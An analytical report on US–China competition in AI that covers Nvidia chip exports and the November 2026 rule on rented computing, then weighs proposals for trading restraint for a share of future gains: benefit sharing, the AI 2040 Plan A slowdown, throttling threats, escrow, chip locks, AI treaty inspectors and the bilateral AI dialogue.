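Users appear to receive a large part of the gains so far. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had been worth $97 billion to American consumers the year before. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month, and the average was $98 for each of about 82 million users. People may misjudge what they would accept, but the total was far more than AI companies were earning from them.

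According to Stanford University's AI Index, the cost of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) between November 2022 and October 2024. Some gains reach other countries for free, because companies such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Chan considers the models of DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies nearly as powerful as the leading American ones. An open-weight model gives other countries capability as well as a useful service, so it shares some power along with the benefits.

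The gains to business are harder to find. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That is a company's claim about its own product, and even if the figure is exact, it measures only how much code the model writes. The software study suggests that a large increase in code can lead to only a small increase in the software people use.

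AI may already be hurting some young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement, and other changes in hiring could explain part of the gap.

These gains do little to reward restraint, because people receive them without it. A shopkeeper in Ohio or Chengdu gets a cheaper chatbot whether or not the two governments race, and may get it sooner if they do. But the gains also shape what officials expect from AI. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of an official economic report, accepts that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, but analyses specialised AI instead. A government that plans on this basis will compare a deal on restraint with growth it can already measure.

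### American chips for China

Computing chips are the closest thing to an interim gain that the United States has sold to China, its rival in AI. Companies need thousands of them to train an advanced model, and the best come from Nvidia. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in order to slow its military modernisation. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how the department tightened the rules a year later by limiting performance density and adding licensing requirements for 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them.

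Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied with the export controls. Its revenue from China and Hong Kong fell from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $5.8 billion in 2022, then rose to $17.1 billion in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025). China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved over those three years only because sales elsewhere grew faster. For a while, the controls affected the quality of the chips China could buy more than the amount it spent on them.

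Sales of the H20, the best chip Nvidia was permitted to sell in China, collapsed in 2025. In one quarter, Nvidia sold about $50 million worth, out of total revenue of $57 billion. The Trump administration had agreed to let it sell AI chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. But Chinese officials were discouraging purchases.

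In December 2025, after meeting Xi, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200. The formal rule followed in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its main conditions:

- Exports to China and Macau could not exceed half the number of chips Nvidia sold to American customers for use at home.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
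- The chips had to pass through the United States and pay a 25% tariff there.
- Chinese buyers had to follow export rules and screen their own customers.

None of these conditions required China to slow its AI development. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials in Washington hoped the sales would weaken China's drive to make its own chips, while they withheld Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the change, similarly arguing that shutting American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

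### Why the chips stayed in Hong Kong

The Chinese government also believed that H200 imports would make the country more dependent on American technology, so it let in very few. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

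By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. If there were five such companies, 50,000 chips had entered mainland China, a twelfth of the number waiting. The stockpile figure comes from unnamed sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would buy about 64,000 chips at the previous year's price of about $300,000 for an eight-chip server. If the stockpile figure is right, most of those chips must have been sold in other quarters or not yet counted as sold.

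Chinese companies wanted more chips than their government would let in. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that the export rules allow. The Chinese government wanted companies to use American chips mainly for training and Chinese ones for running finished models.

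Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its own security. If so, buying American chips has a drawback for Beijing beyond their price, because each sale takes a customer away from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. The sales appealed to Washington because they made China dependent on American chips, and Beijing disliked them for the same reason.

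### The rental route and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use advanced American chips by renting time on them in data centres abroad, particularly in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have introduced worldwide licensing, but in May the Trump administration decided not to enforce it (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). Officials warned data centres about training models for Chinese companies when the models might have a military use, but they did not clearly ban rental.

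On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to close this route. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if their owner later starts renting them to such a company.

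The department also claimed that earlier rules had prohibited these rentals since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with earlier guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that the export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. The law firm also notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the new rule, which it takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. A Chinese company that had rented chips in good faith thus learned that American officials could change the terms of its access and also revise their account of the earlier terms.

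The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China altogether, without giving a reason. The loss was small, since these sales made up only about 2% of its revenue. But The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a bank's forecast that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia said other customers were waiting for the same chips, so its total revenue would not suffer. While demand elsewhere is so strong, China can't count on Nvidia's commercial interests to keep American chips available.

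### Did access change what either side did?

There is little sign that the chip trade made either government more restrained about AI. The United States allowed H200 sales in order to earn money and keep China dependent, then tightened its rules on renting chips during a trade truce. China let in a small number of chips and continued building its own industry, while its companies kept trying to catch up.

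The trade was a weak test of interim gains, though, because nobody had offered chips in return for restraint. It mainly shows how hard it would be to make that exchange. A chip keeps working after buyer and seller fall out, so each delivery permanently strengthens the buyer. The owner of rented computing can cut off the customer, so a leader who wants to be able to punish cheating would rather offer that, while a trailing party that fears the leader will cheat would rather have chips. The events of November gave Beijing a good reason to prefer chips to rented computing, and a stronger reason to prefer chips made in China.

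Large chip sales could also lead China to expect the race to end sooner, since Chan links Chinese doubts about imminent runaway progress to a shortage of computing power. If China had enough chips to bring such progress closer, its companies might begin to behave like developers in a short race, for whom the final prize outweighs everything else. But they would also have less ground to make up, which would make them less likely to behave this way. No evidence yet shows which effect would be stronger.

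The clearest restraint during this period was in trade. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for chip controls. It suspended the ban a year later as part of a truce. Its commerce ministry said the November rule violated understandings between Trump and Xi, and it threatened countermeasures. On 24 November it nonetheless extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

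Xi had reasons to wait that had little to do with AI. He wants stable relations with the United States before a party congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Chinese officials were also watching how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Zhu Feng, a professor at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, but said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that it would not change America's basic choice to compete with China.

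## Proposals for a US–China AI bargain and ways to make a future share credible

The United States has sold chips to China without asking it to slow its AI development in return. Several proposals would offer countries something in exchange for holding back. They range from help for poorer countries to a ten-year slowdown run jointly by the United States and China.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

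*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three things a leading country could share. It could share the resources for building AI, access to finished AI systems, or money, such as part of AI companies' profits. These options differ in how much power they give the recipient and in how easily the leader can take them back:

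| What the leader shares | Effect on the recipient's power | If the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Small, unless it pays for chips or weapons | Payments end, but the recipient keeps what it has |
| Access to AI over the internet | Small, because the leader decides what the AI may do | The recipient loses the service at once |
| Models that anyone can download | Larger, because the recipient can adapt them | The recipient keeps its copies, which slowly become outdated |
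| Chips, data and training methods | Large | The recipient keeps them |

Providing money or internet access mainly shares benefits, while providing chips or training methods also shares power. As in the chip trade, the leading country will usually prefer to offer things it can later withdraw, but a rival that distrusts it will want something it can keep.

Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading countries could make access to AI conditional on following safety rules. This doesn't depend on distant abundance, because a country could lose its access next month. But the arrangement mostly enforces the weaker side's promises. If a country's hospitals depend on American AI, its government will think hard before breaking the rules, but it can do little if the United States breaks them. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit sharing to coerce others, and that it could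 spread dangerous capabilities or make competition worse. They add that it may be unnecessary if markets spread the benefits anyway.

They recommend starting soon with low-risk help, such as digital infrastructure for poorer countries. This could be well worth doing, but most of the countries they have in mind aren't in the race. Kenya's agreement to safety rules, for example, would not slow American or Chinese laboratories. Leading countries may also share benefits to compete. In November 2026, Trump announced that the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) would invest more than $85 million in AI across the region, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). At the price Chinese buyers were paying in October, $85 million would buy about a hundred eight-chip H200 servers.

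### AI 2040: Plan A

In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China strike a bargain to delay superintelligence until 2040. It would have arrived in 2030 if governments had done nothing, according to the AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" and an agreement among all the major powers.

A summary on Substack, *Executive summary*, gives the main steps:

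1. Each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure.
2. The world temporarily stops training new models, probably with checks that data centres are only running finished ones.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.
4. Governments keep AI progress reversible, partly through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's computing power but would then lose its own.
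5. The United States pays its citizens a dividend as unemployment rises.

China would gain power early under this plan. Once its researchers had read an American training method, the United States could not take the knowledge back. The United States would give up much of its lead in return for a slower and more visible Chinese programme.

The plan also narrows the timing gap. The AI Futures Project's economic model projects that world output would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, even with severe limits on AI and robots. At that rate, the world economy would be nearly five times as large after three years. Much of the abundance would therefore arrive before superintelligence, while the slowdown was still in force. Most of China's gains would presumably come from its own factories and data centres, so it would not have to wait for an American payment. But if growth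 were only 7% a year, the plan would offer both countries little immediate reward for accepting intrusive inspections.

The forum essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the AI Futures Project's plan is only half of an agreement, because it details how to observe and destroy computing power but has no procedure for deciding how governments may use it. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI learn on the job. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president phones Xi, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

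The critic compares this with the World Trade Organization, whose procedure for settling disputes is supposed to produce different results from a simple test of strength. A government about to give its greatest rival the power to cripple its economy would want to know how lesser disputes would be handled. The critic doubts that this gap would be easy to fill, because each country would tend to reject any procedure the other accepted.

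A co-author of the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even without one, transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation. This is a reasonable argument that the world would be better off with the plan, but it doesn't explain why either government would sign. The missing procedure also matters for sharing wealth. In an economy that runs on AI, every decision about how much computing a country may use would affect its income, so the two governments' arguments about safety would also determine how abundance is divided.

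The critic also doubts that China would think it needs the deal. The essay puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and lists many fields in which China is ahead, including batteries, solar panels, electricity and industrial robots. A rising power that doesn't expect to lose might not accept inspections on this scale. The author conceded that if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the argument for its joining would be much weaker. The United States would then have more reason to want a deal. Both governments are therefore most likely to be interested at the same time if neither is sure who will be ahead.

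People outside the two governments would have even less assurance of a share. A commenter on the essay argued that any group of governments and companies able to carry out such a plan could agree on a version that left them with all the power. Another participant replied that several governments, some of them democratic, would still be much better than one global dictator. That may be true, but a country outside the agreement would still have no means of claiming its share.

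### Threatening to throttle China

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026) that China would not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that left it permanently in second place. They concluded that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal.

The Chinese reaction to Dario Amodei's September essay supports their view of what China would refuse. Amodei wanted China to cooperate in slowing AI, but he also wanted to keep restricting its access to the best chips and chipmaking equipment. China's state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

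Advanced chips are the obvious thing to restrict. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supplied about two-fifths of China's AI computing before the November rule on renting computing power abroad. Chinese officials say publicly that they have no interest in importing American chips, but the Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that Chinese analysts privately admit their AI companies would suffer greatly without them.

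A threat like this works during the transition and doesn't require either government to care about distant wealth. But China has to believe that it will be spared if it complies. Suppose slowing down would do China 20 units of harm and losing American chips would do it 30. China should slow down if this guarantees access to the chips. If it thinks there is an even chance of losing them anyway, complying has an expected harm of 35 and it should refuse. With these numbers, the threat works only if China puts that chance below one in three.

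In November, the United States gave China little reason for such confidence. It tightened the rule on rented computing without offering to relax it in return for restraint, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that export controls were not up for negotiation. Even if Trump offered to relax them, Congress might not cooperate. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicted that lawmakers would attach further controls to the annual defence bill and that the chip debate would continue into the 2028 election.

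China can also retaliate. When Trump raised tariffs in 2025, China threatened to cut off supplies of rare-earth elements, and Trump lowered the tariffs and sought a truce. The American threat will also weaken as China makes more of its own chips, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. Carrying out the threat would set China further back in AI and might make it more afraid of a power shift.

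### The leader that no longer needs to keep its word

All these proposals face the objection that a country whose AI could safely disable its rival's missiles and data centres could break its promises with little consequence to itself.

A leader might promise its rival 50 out of a total output of 1,000. As long as the rival could cause losses of 60, the leader is better off keeping the promise. If a new defence cuts those possible losses to 20, the leader is better off breaking it. A promise of 15 would still be worth keeping, and if the two countries produced 1 before abundance, 15 is far more than either had then. A modest share is therefore more believable than a generous one, though it is less likely to persuade a country that thinks it could win.

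This objection is weaker if the leader isn't sure of its advantage. A defence that would probably stop every missile still leaves some chance of losing a city, and a government might concede a good deal to avoid that. The objection is strongest when one side gains a large, obvious lead within a few months. No commitment device can force a government in that position to hand over the share it promised. A device can only help beforehand, by delaying the lead, delivering part of the share early, or leaving the trailing party with something the leader cannot easily take away.

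### Small steps and money held by others

Governments can begin with steps that either side could reverse. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. If the Soviet Union had then tested a bomb there, the United States could have resumed its own tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests in August.

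The leader might lose less from a comparable step in AI than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The article concludes that the United States could probably slow down without an agreement and keep its lead, although limits on computing power would shrink that lead somewhat.

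Small steps become less useful when progress is fast. Twelve quarterly steps starting in January 2027 would take until the end of 2029, more than a year after forecasters expect "weakly general" AI. A government can cancel a pause in training overnight, but some other small steps, such as publishing an algorithm, are irreversible.

A third party could hold money that a country would lose if it broke its promise. In January 1981, the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England under the control of Algeria's central bank. Iran then freed 52 American hostages. Because Algeria controlled the money, neither government had to act first and trust the other to follow through.

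The custodian has to be able to resist pressure. In September 2023, Iran freed five Americans in a prisoner exchange after $6 billion of its oil revenue reached accounts in Qatar. The following month, after Hamas attacked Israel, American and Qatari officials agreed to stop Iran from using the money. A country with superintelligence would be able to pressure a custodian even more easily.

Deposits are also limited in size, because no one can deposit wealth that doesn't exist yet. If the United States promised China 5% of a US economy a thousand times its present size, it would owe about $1,500 trillion a year. A $1 trillion deposit would be enormous today but would cover less than 0.1% of one year's payment. Deposits are therefore better suited to guaranteeing a few years of restraint than a share of future abundance.

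### Owning part of the rival's companies

If each country's investors owned part of the other's AI companies, losing the race would cost them less. Suppose the winning companies earn 100 and the losing ones nothing. Without cross-ownership, the winning country's investors receive 100 more than the losing country's. If each country's investors hold 20% of the other's companies, the winner's investors receive 80 and the loser's receive 20, so the difference falls to 60. At 40%, it falls to 20. The shares would have value immediately because their price reflects expected profits, and an owner who doubted the leading country's honesty could sell them early.

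Shares would also give some people in the leading country a reason to oppose a breach, because if the United States expropriated Chinese investors, China might seize American holdings in return. But a country that expects to win would lose little from this retaliation, because its rival's companies would be worth much less by then.

Governments are also reluctant to let rivals own important technology. In 2024, Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, even though TikTok is just a video app. A shareholding big enough to weaken the race would probably worry both countries' security services. It would also do little to reduce either country's fear of attack, because dividends don't protect against a military strike.

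### Chips that neither side controls alone

Joint control of chips addresses that fear more directly, because it gives the trailing party power over something the leader needs. The two countries could place large data centres in third countries and require both governments to approve each big training run. Until abundance arrived, either government could stop work if it thought the other was cheating. But a government might seize the machines on its territory, a risk that also applied to the uranium plants in the 1946 plan for atomic energy. It might also build secret data centres, or find methods that need far fewer chips.

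Plan A's mutual threat of destruction is a harsher form of joint control. It lets the other side destroy the machines after a seizure but does nothing to prevent one. One criticism of Plan A is that the damage might be unequal. If the two economies each produced 100 and losing AI computing cost the United States 40 and China 15, China's share of their combined output would rise from 50% to 59%. A government that cared mainly about rank might start the destruction for that reason alone.

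The critic also contrasts the threat with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know what a launch would mean. Nothing similar would reveal that a rival was close to an AI breakthrough, so a president might have to rely on experts who disagree. The president might then destroy the world's data centres over a false alarm, or hesitate until the threat no longer worked.

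Limits could also be built into the chips. A chip might run for a month and then stop unless it received a new digital code. If the code required keys from both governments, neither could use the chips alone. This would solve part of the earlier problem with chip sales, because the United States could stop chips it had already delivered by withholding its key. China could be as sure of its own influence only if American data centres needed its key too.

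China already distrusts chips that the United States might control. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "back doors" in the H20. Millions of chips now in use don't have such locks, and a government that held locked chips would have years to try to remove the locks. The United States could also replace locked chips more easily than China could. The locks would work best in the early years, while a secret supply of unlocked chips was too small to give either country a decisive lead.

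### Treaties and AI inspectors

A treaty can define the share, the limits and what counts as a breach. This makes cheating more embarrassing and may give other countries a reason to punish it. In the United States, a treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so Senate approval would show that the promise had backing beyond one president. But winning that support would be slow, and a president might still withdraw from the treaty. Once a country no longer needed partners, a damaged reputation would do it little harm.

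AI might make a treaty easier to check. Inspectors who see enough to detect cheating usually also learn secrets they could use elsewhere. An AI inspector could read a laboratory's records, report only whether it had exceeded a limit, and then be erased. It could also audit a company's accounts to check that the company wasn't moving profits into subsidiaries to avoid paying a promised 5% share.

Both governments would have to trust the AI inspector, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. They might build it together from published code, but the country with better AI could still be better at hiding things from it. A good enough inspector may also come too late. Less capable versions could still uncover cheating sooner, which helps as long as the country that discovers it can respond.

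### The US–China dialogue

The two governments began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. Neither country had to give up a lead in AI or share its profits to make that commitment.

AI came up again in September 2026, during trade consultations before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. At the summit, the governments agreed to create a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with its next meeting due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting serious incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI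 tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

The word "benefits" left room to discuss shared gains, but the gains the two countries negotiated came from ordinary trade. They extended their tariff truce and agreed to seek better tariffs on up to $30 billion of goods each way, and China promised to buy American coal, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026).

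On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that Bessent said the dialogue had begun. Bessent planned to meet Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen the following week. The Los Angeles Times listed their topics as cooperation on safety, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for emergencies. It also reported that their earlier talks, most recently in New York, had produced few tangible results.

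Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

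Bessent also mentioned his own conversation with Chinese officials, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. It is unclear whether this was the dialogue meeting due by November or whether it produced anything. No topic reported before or after the summit involved sharing future AI wealth or paying for a slowdown.

Even people who want more US–China dialogue on AI tend to leave wealth out of it. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, written with help from an AI system he calls Astra, suggests quarterly meetings in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, on dangers that neither government can handle alone, such as accidental nuclear escalation, engineered diseases and uncontrolled AI. Bishop does not expect either country to compromise its economic or technological interests, which makes the proposal easier to accept but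 leaves the AI race largely unchanged.

Bessent took a similar view of the Shenzhen agreement, saying it had nothing to do with competition. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he added that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. A deal that guaranteed that lead would leave China permanently in second place, which Goldstein and Salib think it would never accept.
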